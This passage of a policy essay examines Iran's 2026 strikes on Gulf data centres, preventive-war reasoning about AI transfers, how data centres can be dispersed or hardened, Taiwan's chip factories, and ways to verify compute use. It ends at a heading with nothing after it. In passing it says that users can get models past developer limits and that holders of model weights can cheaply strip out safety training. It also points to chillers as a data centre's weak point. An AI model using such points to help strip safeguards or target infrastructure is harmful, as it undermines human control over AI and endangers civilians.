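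RUSI offers a second explanation that complements the first. The Gulf states have spent heavily to persuade foreign companies that they are a safe place to invest, and an attack on a data centre damages their reputation for safety. It also hurts American technology companies, whose shares make up much of the US stock market's value. When banking apps stop working, even people who live far from any military base notice the war.

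Iran's other targets support this. Iran also hit ports, energy plants and airports, and Soliman mentions a strike on a five-star resort in Dubai. The Guards named about 18 companies on one of their lists, including Boeing and Tesla, so they were looking for famous American names as much as for computing power.

CSIS's Joseph Farsakh argues that the states closest to Washington suffered most. The UAE had recognised Israel and worked closely with its intelligence services. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait kept more distance, and Iran hit them with "less ferocity". If he is right, the UAE's political alignment put it in danger, and American chips were only one sign of that alignment. But keeping a distance gave limited protection, since Iranian strikes on Ras Laffan stopped Qatar's production of liquefied natural gas. Farsakh also does not separate the effect of alignment from other factors that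 might have drawn strikes, such as the number of American bases in each country.

### Were the data centres serving the American military?

Responsible Statecraft blames Washington for using commercial computing to fight its wars. It cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. Farsakh goes further, stating that the same Amazon infrastructure hosted Gulf banks while processing American targeting data.

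Amazon is one of four companies that share a Pentagon cloud contract worth $9 billion. But it has 39 regions around the world, and neither Responsible Statecraft nor Farsakh shows that the buildings in the UAE or Bahrain did any work for the American military. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the Pentagon has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations, and that the version of Claude on Amazon's cloud was the unclassified one.

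RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used these data centres for military work. Iran's March statement also suggests that it didn't know, since it presented the strikes as a way to find out what the data centres did.

Iran also had a legal reason to say publicly that the data centres provided military support, whatever its real motive for the strikes. A data centre is a lawful target only if it serves an army and the expected military gain outweighs the harm to civilians.

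The explanation that Iran meant to interrupt military work is weakest for the July strikes. Amazon's Bahrain region had been disrupted since 1 March and was listed as unavailable before the strikes, so it can have been doing little military work. The strikes could still punish Amazon or delay its repairs, and they gave Iran a success to announce.

Even if the military explanation were entirely correct, the strikes would not be preventive, because Iran would have bombed the data centres for what they were doing at the time. Such strikes still endanger a recipient, which may not know what the supplier's armed forces are running on its soil. Responsible Statecraft argues that Washington should at least consult its partners first.

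### Did Iran want to stop the Gulf's AI build-out?

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the main case that Iran meant its attacks to make investors hesitate. Tehran, he writes, understands that data centres are the future of the Gulf's economy after oil. This reading comes closest to preventive war, because most of the harm Iran wanted would be to projects not yet built.

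Some of Iran's choices fit a preventive motive. G42 was one of only two non-American firms on the list of 29 targets. The Guards singled out Stargate UAE when little of it had been built. Iran also left Chinese data centres in the Gulf alone, though it had many other reasons not to attack Chinese property.

However, Soliman cites no Iranian document or official for his account of Tehran's aims, and Iran's choice of targets suggests otherwise. Iran bombed data centres that had been running for years and only threatened the huge campus under construction, whereas one would expect a preventive attacker to do the opposite.

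The threat looks more like coercion than prevention. A state planning to destroy a building site has little reason to publish photographs of it first. Iran showed that it could hit Stargate, which gave the United States and the UAE something to lose if the war went on. That leverage lasts only while the campus is standing. The threat could also have been partly preventive, since frightened investors may cancel a project even if it is never attacked.

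The American rule that gave the UAE much easier access to AI chips took effect on 10 July. If the rule had alarmed Iran into attacking, the UAE would have been the obvious target. Eleven days later, Iran instead fired missiles at Amazon's facilities in Bahrain, which the rule did not cover.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, is often quoted on the strikes, but his argument differs from Soliman's. He called them "a harbinger of what's to come" and expects attacks on data centres to become more common as AI becomes more important. In the remarks Kahn collects, he does not say that Iran was trying to keep the Gulf from acquiring AI. An attacker might instead bomb a data centre because so much already depends on it.

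In May, Soliman judged that Iran's attempt had failed, because Gulf governments were pressing on and the investor Brookfield had confirmed a $20 billion partnership in Qatar. That judgement now looks premature. Pure DC, a British developer, paused its investment decisions in Abu Dhabi because of the war. In September, MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that OpenAI, which had planned to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus, still had not signed a lease. OpenAI has not explained the delay, which may be unrelated to the strikes. Even if the strikes did slow the build-out, that would not show that Iran launched them for that purpose.

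Iran may have had a preventive motive for the strikes, but no evidence supports this. Such a motive is a little more plausible for the threat to Stargate. Retaliation and a wish to hurt the Gulf's economies explain nearly everything Iran did on their own. Historians learned why China shelled Quemoy in 1954 from an internal telegram, but nobody outside Tehran has yet seen comparable evidence about the strikes on Amazon's data centres.

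### Warnings before the war

Analysts had foreseen attacks on data centres for two different reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2025 that states would sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres to stop it from building overwhelmingly powerful AI. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, expected attacks in more ordinary wars. He had told Fortune that as armies relied more on drones and robots, their enemies would attack the distant command centres and data centres that control these machines, which could spread a local conflict across a region.

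Kallenborn had also co-written a study of infrastructure that the whole world depends on, including data centres and undersea cables. Kahn reports that he spoke to senior officials in many countries for the study and came to believe that hardly anyone was studying such dangers methodically. His best-known sentence on the subject is that data centres will attract more attacks if they become hubs for military information. In Kahn's article he is commenting on the strikes, but Responsible Statecraft presents the sentence as a warning from before them.

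Iran's strikes look much more like the war Kallenborn describes than the one Hendrycks and colleagues describe. This hardly refutes Hendrycks and colleagues, because nobody was building superintelligence in Bahrain and their theory concerns great powers racing towards it.

### Evidence about sharing AI

Iran has shown that a state at war will attack commercial data centres in a country allied with the United States, even where American troops are stationed. Only about one in 18 of its missiles and drones got through, but a few of those disrupted service for Amazon's customers for months. A near miss damaged the first site in Bahrain. Winter-Levy points out that an attacker can take a data centre offline without hitting the servers, by destroying some of its chillers, the cooling machines that usually stand outside.

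Iran's strikes on the data centres do not show that sharing AI brought on the war. The United States and Israel started it, with Iran's nuclear programme among their targets, and Iran first struck the data centres a day later. Iran had left the Gulf's data centres alone for the nine months since the Abu Dhabi campus was unveiled, even during its war with Israel and the United States in June 2025. A rival determined to strike at its first opportunity, as in Benson and Smith's model, would not have waited, but one that preferred to strike when the project was nearly ready, as in Bas and Coe's, might have. The delay therefore does not prove that Iran was unworried.

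The new AI deals also did not put these buildings in danger. Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its Emirati one in 2022, so both would have been in range on 1 March even if Washington had never approved any advanced chips for G42.

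## How the location and protection of data centres change the incentive

Amazon chose the sites for its data centres in Bahrain and the UAE years before the war and gave them the industry's usual security. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* describes such buildings as protected against intruders but not against drones and missiles. Suppliers and recipients can do little about Iran's motives, but they decide where to build the next data centres and how to protect them. Those decisions affect how much a rival could gain by attacking.

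### Three ways to prevent an attack

In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three strategies for preventing attacks on AI development.

"Protect and preempt" means making an attack unlikely to succeed. Air defences, concealment, thick walls and duplicate sites all help. Destroying the rival's missiles before it can fire them might also help, but it could start the war it was meant to avoid. The defender pays for most of this up front, and gaps are dangerous because an attacker can choose the weakest point.

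A low chance of success also won't deter an attacker who risks almost nothing. Joe Dominguez, who runs the power company Constellation, asked Axios who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. One drone would not destroy a whole campus, and retaliation would hurt the attacker far more than losing the drone, but protection clearly works better when something else makes attacking risky.

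"Threaten and respond" discourages attacks through the threat of punishment. It works only if the rival believes the threat and the punishment is severe enough. Retaliating in kind may not be. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that the United States answered Iran's strikes by attacking an Iranian data centre. A state that is behind in AI may be happy to lose one of its data centres in exchange for destroying one of its enemy's.

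"Reassure and reward" makes peace more attractive. Mueller's examples include joint development, openness about what a project is for, and deliberately leaving one's own machines exposed. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves. For Iran, that might mean sanctions relief that lasts only while it leaves the data centres alone.

### Why protection and reassurance conflict

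Mueller warns that nobody can "maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". If Iran knows it can destroy a data centre in the UAE next year, it has less need to destroy it this year. The UAE can't credibly promise to stay harmless once it is stronger, but it would risk losing the data centre if it broke the promise. Burying the data centre would remove that reassurance.

The argument for leaving data centres exposed is sound if a recipient can keep them safe by behaving well. But in 2026 Iran hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain after the United States and Israel attacked it. If a rival punishes the recipient for what the supplier does, the recipient gains little by staying vulnerable. Deliberate exposure is therefore a poor choice in the Gulf, whatever its merits between the United States and China.

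Preparing to punish an attacker can also undermine reassurance, because the missiles that let a state retaliate also let it attack first. Keeping backup copies and spare machines elsewhere largely avoids these trade-offs, because it doesn't threaten rivals. So does getting better at identifying attackers.

### Distance, bases and spare capacity

Building farther away is the simplest protection, and it might cost the supplier little. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* finds that a 100-megawatt site costs about the same in the UAE as in the United States. It suggests that American companies may be drawn to the UAE by subsidies, other business that comes with the investment, or a hedge against delays at home. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, also account for how soon a site starts earning money. Using pre-war figures,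 they estimate that its lifetime value is 3.5% higher in the UAE than in the United States, with Finland and Canada ranking just behind the United States.

The recipient would give up more if the data centres were abroad. A government can tax and regulate data centres on its own soil, and a foreign provider would find it harder to cut off that government's armed forces from them in a crisis. The UAE therefore wants them on its territory, and Iran might want them gone for much the same reason.

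Moving a data centre away from one rival can bring it closer to another. Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything* quotes a forecast that companies could divert projects from the Gulf to Southeast Asia, Japan and Australia. A data centre in Japan would be safe from Iran but well within China's reach. However, Mark Whyte of the consultancy Control Risks thinks the war has not fundamentally changed companies' calculations.

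In peacetime, placing a data centre beside an American military base should discourage a preventive attack, because the attack might kill American troops and bring the United States into a war. Once the United States and Iran are fighting, that deterrent is largely gone and the data centre is next to a target. Mueller mentions putting assets near civilians as a way to make retaliation more credible, while Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites so that an attack on AI facilities would not endanger cities. Remote sites seem better for the Gulf, where the threat of retaliation did not prevent the strikes.

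Another option is to train new models at home and only run finished ones abroad. This should give China less reason to attack the foreign site, since bombing it would not slow the development of better American models. It also keeps the recipient dependent because, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, a local copy falls behind without updates from its developer. This arrangement would do less to calm Iran, which has more reason to worry about what the Emirati armed forces could do with today's models than about where future models are trained. The arrangement also might not last. According to Just Security, the chips that Gulf companies want could let them train their own frontier models.

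Spare capacity in other allied countries reduces what an attacker can achieve, because customers can move to it. But leaving machines idle is expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. It would be more realistic to use the reserve for work that can be paused in an emergency, such as research experiments. Customers would also need working cables to reach the reserve. CSIS notes that cuts to four cables in the Red Sea in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

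### The UAE's plan to disperse and bury its data centres

In September 2026 Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that the UAE was revising its plan for the 5-gigawatt campus. The project would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile site. The 1-gigawatt first phase would stay near Al Dhafra Air Base, with extra protection from aerial attack. Officials were considering putting some later sites underground and the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also included interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete, backup power and backup cooling.

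These details come from six anonymous sources, and Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to final. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the specifics under review.

Spreading a project across several sites makes each successful strike less valuable. In the earlier example, a raid with a 5% chance of destroying a project worth 100 to the attacker was worthwhile if the attacker would lose less than 5 by launching it. With ten equal sites, destroying one would be worth at most 10, so at the same odds the attacker would have to lose less than 0.5. But ten sites are harder to defend than one. If the UAE can't buy more interceptors, each site gets a tenth of them, and a raid's chance of success will rise above 5%.

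Dispersal will also come late. The research group Epoch AI projected that the first gigawatt would be running around the start of 2028. Nearly all of the project's working machines will be beside the air base until other sites open, and that site will still hold a fifth of the total when all 5 gigawatts are finished.

Burying the most important machines protects them best, but the UAE's mountains are in the north and northeast, closer to Iran than Al Dhafra is. A rival can also infer from a bunker which machines matter most. If the military's computing is inside a mountain and the banks' is on the surface, Iran will find it harder to justify hitting the banks' machines as a military target, but it may also conclude that the UAE is hiding something important in the mountain.

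Building a data centre underground does not protect it against every attacker. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, and in June 2025 the United States bombed it with very heavy weapons designed for such targets. Iran has not shown that it has comparable weapons, so burying data centres would protect the UAE from Iran better than burying Fordow protected Iran from the United States.

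### What war adds to time and cost

Phillips-Robins and colleagues used their financial model to test how the war might affect a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE. The delays and price increases in the table are their assumptions, and the last column is the model's result.

| Scenario | Added building time | Added cost, apart from computers | Yearly war insurance, as a share of investment | Lifetime value compared with an American site |
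|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | Not included | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 12 months | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

Building costs look reasonable so far. MEED's *War premium hits Gulf construction costs* (2026) reports a forecast by the firm Matthews that building costs in the UAE would rise by up to 12% in 2026. Even a large increase would raise the total investment by a much smaller percentage, because computers make up 70 to 80% of it and cost about the same everywhere.

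The insurance assumption may be too low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. If that is a yearly price, fully insuring the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, which Epoch AI values at $7.6 billion, would cost $380 million a year. The long-war scenario includes only $76 million.

Integrated Security Systems, a company that sells blast-proof panels, estimates that features such as perimeter walls and server protection would raise costs by 5 to 7%, according to *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues. That would add $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion to the $30 billion first phase, or roughly a quarter as much if the percentage applies only to the buildings. The estimate doesn't cover tunnels or interceptors. Philip Wray, an insurer interviewed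 by CNN, doubts that much can be done to harden data centres against bombs and drones.

Construction delays can also raise the risk of an attack. The delays in the two war scenarios would lengthen the average building time from 22 months before the war to 28 and 34 months. In the worked example based on Benson and Smith's model, where the rival needs a year to organise an attack, the chance of war rises from about 45% at 22 months to 57% at 28 and 65% at 34. The payoffs behind these figures are invented, but the direction of the change is informative. A somewhat slower project gives the rival more time to attack without making the project less threatening. In this example, the rival would prefer to wait only if construction took more than four and a half years on average.

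The first two buildings seem to have avoided serious delay. In November 2025, before the war, they were only partly built, and Epoch AI projected that they would be running by December 2026. Nagraj reported on 8 December 2026 that they were complete. Future sites may be seriously delayed, especially if they are underground.

### When protection hurries an attacker

Protection that arrives late can provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Suppose a raid now would have a 50% chance of stopping a transfer that takes two years on average. With the same invented payoffs as before, fighting now is worth 0.25 per period to the rival, halfway between the 0.4 it gets if the raid works and the 0.1 it gets if the transfer goes through. The most it can get by waiting a year is

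0.1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.258

so it waits. Now suppose the rival learns that new defences will cut the raid's chance of success to 20% within a year. Fighting later will then be worth only 0.16, and waiting is worth

0.1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.16) = 0.217

The rival attacks immediately. It would have stayed at peace if the defences had been there from the beginning. It would also have stayed at peace, though only just, if its chance of success had fallen by five percentage points a year instead of by thirty all at once.

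Israel's leaders reasoned this way about Fordow. In 2012 Ehud Barak, then defence minister, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity" in which Israeli bombs could no longer stop its nuclear programme. Israel did not attack that year. One reason may be that the United States had bombs that could still reach the plant, so there would still be a chance to stop Iran after Israel's own deadline had passed.

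The danger is smaller if a data centre's defences are ready before its chips arrive. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so an early attack on a half-built site would destroy mostly concrete. The best time to attack is after the chips arrive but before the defences are ready. A supplier can eliminate this gap by refusing to ship chips until the protection is finished. The UAE can follow this order at its later sites, but it is adding protection to the first phase while the buildings are already going up.

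### American staff, ownership and guarantees

A supplier's people and property on a site do not always prevent an attack, though they might deter an attacker who does not want to harm them. Attackers struck Osirak despite the French technicians there and Amazon's buildings despite their American ownership. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, told CNN that from Iran's point of view Amazon "might as well have an American flag painted all over it".

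By contrast, Israel and the United States did not attack the Bushehr nuclear power station, which had Russian staff, in June 2025. The danger of fallout was another reason not to bomb it, so the Russians' presence may not have been decisive. Still, the cases suggest that a supplier's presence deters best when the attacker wants to stay on good terms with the supplier. Israel had reasons to avoid a quarrel with Russia, but Iran was already at war with the United States.

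If so, the Gulf states may have given up some protection when they promised, according to CNN, to drop Chinese technology in return for American AI partnerships. Iran left Chinese data centres in the region alone. It would probably have been more careful with a campus that Chinese companies also used, although the US government would never have approved the chips for such a campus.

A formal promise of defence could add a stated intention to fight, which staff and property don't provide. CSIS expected computing power to bind Washington more tightly to the Gulf's security, but Just Security found that Gulf governments were instead dealing with the effects of a war that the United States had helped to start. The UAE has no mutual defence treaty with the United States. Qatar had something close to a guarantee, an October 2025 executive order in which President Trump said he would regard any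 armed attack on Qatar as a threat to American security. Within six months, Iranian strikes had stopped Qatar's production of liquefied gas.

That is a harsh test, because the United States was already bombing Iran and had little left to threaten. A guarantee should deter more in peacetime, when the rival can still avoid a war. It also has to apply from the day the transfer becomes known. NATO's 2008 promise of membership to Georgia left a gap between the announcement and any protection, as would a promise to defend a data centre only once it opened.

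Covert sabotage weakens any American promise to retaliate. Suppose retaliation would do 50 units of harm to the attacker, but Washington has only a 30% chance of identifying the attacker confidently enough to act. The expected harm is then only 15 units. The 1979 explosions that damaged Osirak's reactor cores took place in France, which was supplying the reactor, and France did not retaliate against Israel. A saboteur could similarly reach chips in a factory or warehouse, before any air defences in Abu Dhabi could protect them. Data centres also often fail for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage harder to recognise.

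Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide usually do less damage. A good guarantee may therefore lead a determined rival to choose sabotage that delays a project by months, which is still better for the recipient than a missile strike.

### Taiwan's chip factories

China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, so American AI already depends on factories within easy range of China. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes Taiwan as betting that its technology, from advanced chips to drone swarms, can deter Beijing.

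Drones would deter an invasion of Taiwan by making it harder. The island's chip factories, often called its "silicon shield", are supposed to deter one because China would lose a supplier and the United States would have a strong reason to fight. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) raises the possibility that a Dutch lithography machine, which prints circuits onto chips, could deter a war over Taiwan where aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons do not. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) warns that dependence on these factories could become a trap for the United States.

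The threat of losing Taiwanese chips deters China less now that American export controls keep the best AI chips from Chinese buyers. China still imports many ordinary chips from Taiwan, but a war would cut off less of the technology it most wants than before. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested in 2021 that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, but this would deter only a government that wanted the factories more than the island.

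China has a motive to attack Taiwan's chip factories preventively to hold back American AI, but doing so would not quickly end the American lead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made only 1 to 4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, presumably counting American designs made in Taiwan. Destroying the factories would shrink that gap faster than China could by expanding its own production. But American companies would keep the chips they already have. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025 and China had 14%, so the United States would keep a lead of about five to one until its machines wore out or became obsolete, which takes three to six years. China would start a war with a nuclear power and still be behind for most of that time.

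As TSMC builds more factories abroad, China could do less harm to American AI by striking Taiwan, which gives it a reason to strike early. But the United States would also have less reason to defend Taiwan, so a Chinese government that mainly wants the island would do better to wait. Neither change looks close. In *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026), the former White House official David Feith calls Taiwan's role irreplaceable for the foreseeable future and says that problems such as factory permits may limit what Taiwanese companies can build in the United States. He also says it would be a concern if Taiwan underinvested in "asymmetric" defence, the comparatively cheap weapons that a small state can use against a larger one.

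China's restraint so far is weak evidence that the shield works. China has not invaded Taiwan since the chip factories became important, but it also did not invade in the nearly four decades before TSMC was founded in 1987. The factories probably add a little to deterrence, because an attack would damage China's own industry, and they are unlikely to be the main reason for a war.

Iran has even less reason to spare data centres in the Gulf. American sanctions keep it from being an ordinary customer of Amazon or OpenAI, so it loses almost nothing when their machines stop. China could lose more, because Chinese companies may be able to rent computing power in the Gulf that they can't buy at home.

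## Verification and limits on use: what could reassure a rival

Iran might still leave American data centres in the Gulf alone if it were sure that they would not weaken it later. A promise from the UAE would not be enough, so Iran would want verification, which means any way for one state to check that another is keeping to a limit. But many of the tools for verifying how a data centre is used are unfinished.

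### What a rival can see for itself

Iran can use satellite images to estimate how much computing power the UAE has. The images show buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and a site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. Underground sites would be harder to count, and satellites can't detect computing power that the Emirati armed forces rent in another country.

It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. Training a large model makes thousands of chips work in step, so a sensor on the power supply might distinguish training from everyday use. Iran would need the operator's cooperation to distinguish civilian from military use.

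A rival can partly tell from public documents who controls the machines, since American export rules name the approved buyers. The contracts would show who can log in and whether the American operator may refuse a customer, but they are private. Even with the contracts, a rival could not tell whether Washington would enforce them in a war.

A data-centre operator can also switch a server from a bank's work to an air force's in minutes. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another of the essays published by Kreps and colleagues, write that armed forces could convert civilian AI systems to military use in hours instead of months. Osirak would have needed months or years to make enough plutonium for a bomb, so inspectors who came every few weeks had a reasonable chance of noticing in time. A monthly inspection of a data centre would therefore give little assurance about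 how it would be used the following week.

### How the technical checks would work

Location checks are the simplest of the main proposals. They use the time a signal takes to travel:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret digital key into each chip.
2. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server measures the delay. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can be at most about 200 kilometres away by cable.

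A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its response, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the key. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to check chips' locations this way. Such checks can show the United States that chips sold to Abu Dhabi have not ended up in Shenzhen. Iran would learn almost nothing new from them, because it already assumes the chips are in Abu Dhabi.

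Inspectors could learn more from records of past computing. In one design, the chips regularly save a short digital fingerprint of the model they are training, and the operator keeps a full log of the training run. An inspector then picks parts of the log at random and reruns the training they record on a trusted machine. If the fingerprints match, those parts are genuine. If the operator had falsified 5% of the log, an inspector who checked 60 parts would have about a 95% chance of finding a false one.

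The method suits training better than everyday use, because repeating a customer's queries would expose the customer's data. Cloud companies already keep usage logs, but a rival has no reason to believe logs that the operator could have edited. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the technology for checking the abilities of AI systems as still "relatively nascent". It also points out that a rival would have to believe both that the AI systems it knows about can't or won't be used against it and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. Ruling out unknown systems might require tracking most of a country's compute.

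Inspectors could count chips, compare serial numbers, seal cabinets and interview staff. This would require the host's consent but no new technology, and American officials already visit foreign buyers to check on exported goods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more ambitious scheme, led by the United States and China, to limit the training of new models. The scheme is meant for governments that do not trust each other, but it would preserve access to current AI applications that Scher and colleagues consider safe. A recipient could therefore obey the limits on training while its armed forces used today's models to plan operations.

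Finally, the supplier could keep the power to cut off access. This already works for models that customers use online, as the American order of June 2026 showed. For exported chips, one proposal is a permit that expires. The chip would run only with a valid permit, so the supplier could stop it by not renewing the permit. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no "kill switches" and should not have them. Researchers are also designing hardware that could enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on training models above a certain size. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that such hardware may take "several years" to develop.

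| Method | State of the technology | What the supplier gains | What Iran would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Software exists for recent chips | Evidence that nobody has smuggled the chips | Almost nothing |
| Records of computing | Ordinary logs exist, but tamper-proof ones are still research | Evidence of what customers have trained | The same, if it trusted the records |
| Inspections | Possible now, if the host agrees | A count of the chips | Some knowledge of who uses the site, on that day |
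| Cutting off online access | Works now | A way to stop misuse | Depends on its trust in Washington |
| Switching off exported chips | Research | A way to stop misuse after delivery | Depends on its trust in Washington |

### Checks that serve the supplier

Most of these proposals are meant to assure the United States that its chips will not leak to China. Iran would care about different limits, and to be reassured it would need to receive the verification results itself. American licences can require companies to report to the Commerce Department, but they cannot require companies to report to Iran.

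Iran may have no limit on military use to verify, because the Emirati armed forces are approved buyers of advanced chips. Even a perfect inspection system would confirm to Iran that the UAE was allowed to do what Iran fears.

Iran would also have to trust monitoring equipment made by its enemy. It has good reason not to. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged its centrifuges around 2010. China has similar suspicions, and in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged hidden controls in chips made for the Chinese market. A neutral organisation could build and run the equipment instead, but it would still need access to American hardware designs.

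The recipient may dislike the checks too. The Emirati government wants computing power that will be reliable in a crisis, and an American off-switch makes it less reliable. If Washington used the switch freely, the UAE would have a reason to buy chips from China.

### The locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe

The United States has kept nuclear bombs at allied air bases in Europe since the 1950s, and allied pilots would drop some of them in a war. At first, little more than a few American guards prevented an ally from taking a usable bomb. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, known as permissive action links, to be installed. An allied crew cannot arm the bomb without a code that the Americans hold.

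The Soviet Union particularly feared West German control of nuclear weapons. It could not inspect the locks, but it could see why the United States would want them, since Washington did not want an ally to start a nuclear war on its behalf. In the early 1960s, American officials also shared some basic nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

Iran could similarly believe that the United States wants to keep control of its AI chips. But the locks never protected the Soviet Union from an American decision to use the bombs. Patell and Guest note in a footnote that the locks restrain individuals, not the armed forces as a whole, but they still take them as evidence that a state can credibly lock some weapons.

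AI is harder to lock than a nuclear bomb. A bomb stays locked unless the president decides to release it, and it still deters attack while locked. A data centre is useful only when it is running, so the supplier must notice misuse and then decide to stop it. By then, the recipient's air force may already have a list of targets that the model helped to draw up. If someone copies the weights, they can run the model on machines that the supplier can't switch off.

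The closest equivalent to a nuclear lock would be to keep the most dangerous abilities switched off by default. For example, a supplier could run a model that refused to plan attacks until a named American official approved. Patell and Guest discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. They warn that users can still get models to do things that developers tried to prevent, and that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the training that instills such limits. This sort of limit therefore depends on the supplier running the model rather than handing over the weights.

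### Why it is hard to inspect only the military part

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that ordinary arms control can work for AI. They place AI in a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses look almost identical and the technology is used throughout both the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look closely to tell these uses apart and catch cheating, but because the technology is so widespread, close inspection also exposes commercial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement.

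One objection to an "IAEA for AI" is that inspections could reveal too many of the host's secrets. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about the host's tanks and aircraft. To verify limits on a large AI model, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owners use it.

Such inspections would have to be very thorough in Abu Dhabi, where the campus's 1-gigawatt first phase could hold about 350,000 chips of the kind approved for G42. An inspector who correctly accounted for 99% of them would miss 3,500, a small share of the campus's chips but a lot of computing power for one country's air defences.

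*The Manhattan Trap* reaches the opposite conclusion about superintelligence. It argues that states could verify a ban because a project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI and would be separate from the wider economy. The two arguments are compatible because they concern different limits. A frontier training run needs many chips working together for a long time, while a military application can run on a few servers in a data center that mostly runs banking software. A ban on training frontier models in the Gulf would therefore be easier to verify than a ban on military use, but Iran has more reason to care about military use.

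Vaynman and Volpe still think cooperation is possible. They suggest that governments deliberately make military AI easier to recognise, for instance by running it on separate networks with distinctive hardware. They give the example of rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed space rockets and long-range missiles in similar ways. Later they put the missiles in hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground. This made the two easy to tell apart, although it wasn't done to help inspectors.

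The UAE's idea of putting military data inside mountains could have the same effect. If all military work moved there, the UAE could invite inspectors to confirm that none remained in the surface halls. This would do more to protect the civilian sites than to reassure Iran, which would still worry about the mountain.

Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading AI states and companies to set such standards. Members would have to separate military from civilian AI, and companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as keeping access to profitable markets. Pax Silica already includes many of the relevant governments, but it has no such rules and China is not a member. A cartel of American allies might make Emirati military computing easier to identify, but it would give Iran no say in how the UAE used it.

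### When inspections help an attacker

Inspections can also help a rival choose targets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this danger is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that they help the other side attack. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, states keep arming even though a deal would save them money.

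One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors searching for forbidden weapons also learned about the security forces that protected Saddam Hussein. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, their targets included those forces. Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict between openness and security in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

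In the worked example based on Benson and Smith's model, the two effects of inspection work against each other. With the earlier payoffs, the rival expects 0.1 from a war after the transfer and barely prefers waiting to a raid with a 50% chance of success. Inspections could raise that chance to, say, 70% by showing the rival which halls matter and where the power and cooling enter.

| What the rival expects from a war after the transfer, once it has seen the inspection results | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Result |
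|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, because it largely believes the limits | 0.340 | 0.343 | Waits |
| 0.13, because it has doubts | 0.319 | 0.302 | Attacks |

The payoffs are invented, but they show that partly convincing inspections can be worse than none. Inspections that reveal how to attack the site must also give the rival information that makes an attack less attractive.

How much an inspection reveals depends on the site. Iran already has satellite images of the campus in Abu Dhabi, so an inspector could reveal only a little more that would help it attack. Inspecting a secret site inside a mountain would reveal far more. Dispersing and hiding data centres protects them from missiles but therefore makes it riskier to open them to inspectors.

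Openness can have other unwelcome effects. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model states racing to use a dangerous military technology. In their model, revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk of a disaster. A plausible reason is that states compete harder when they discover they are almost level, and can relax when they discover a wide gap. The model is about accidents rather than attacks, but Iran could react similarly to an inspection, which might show that Emirati military AI was trivial or that Iran had underestimated it.

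### Promises that would hurt to break

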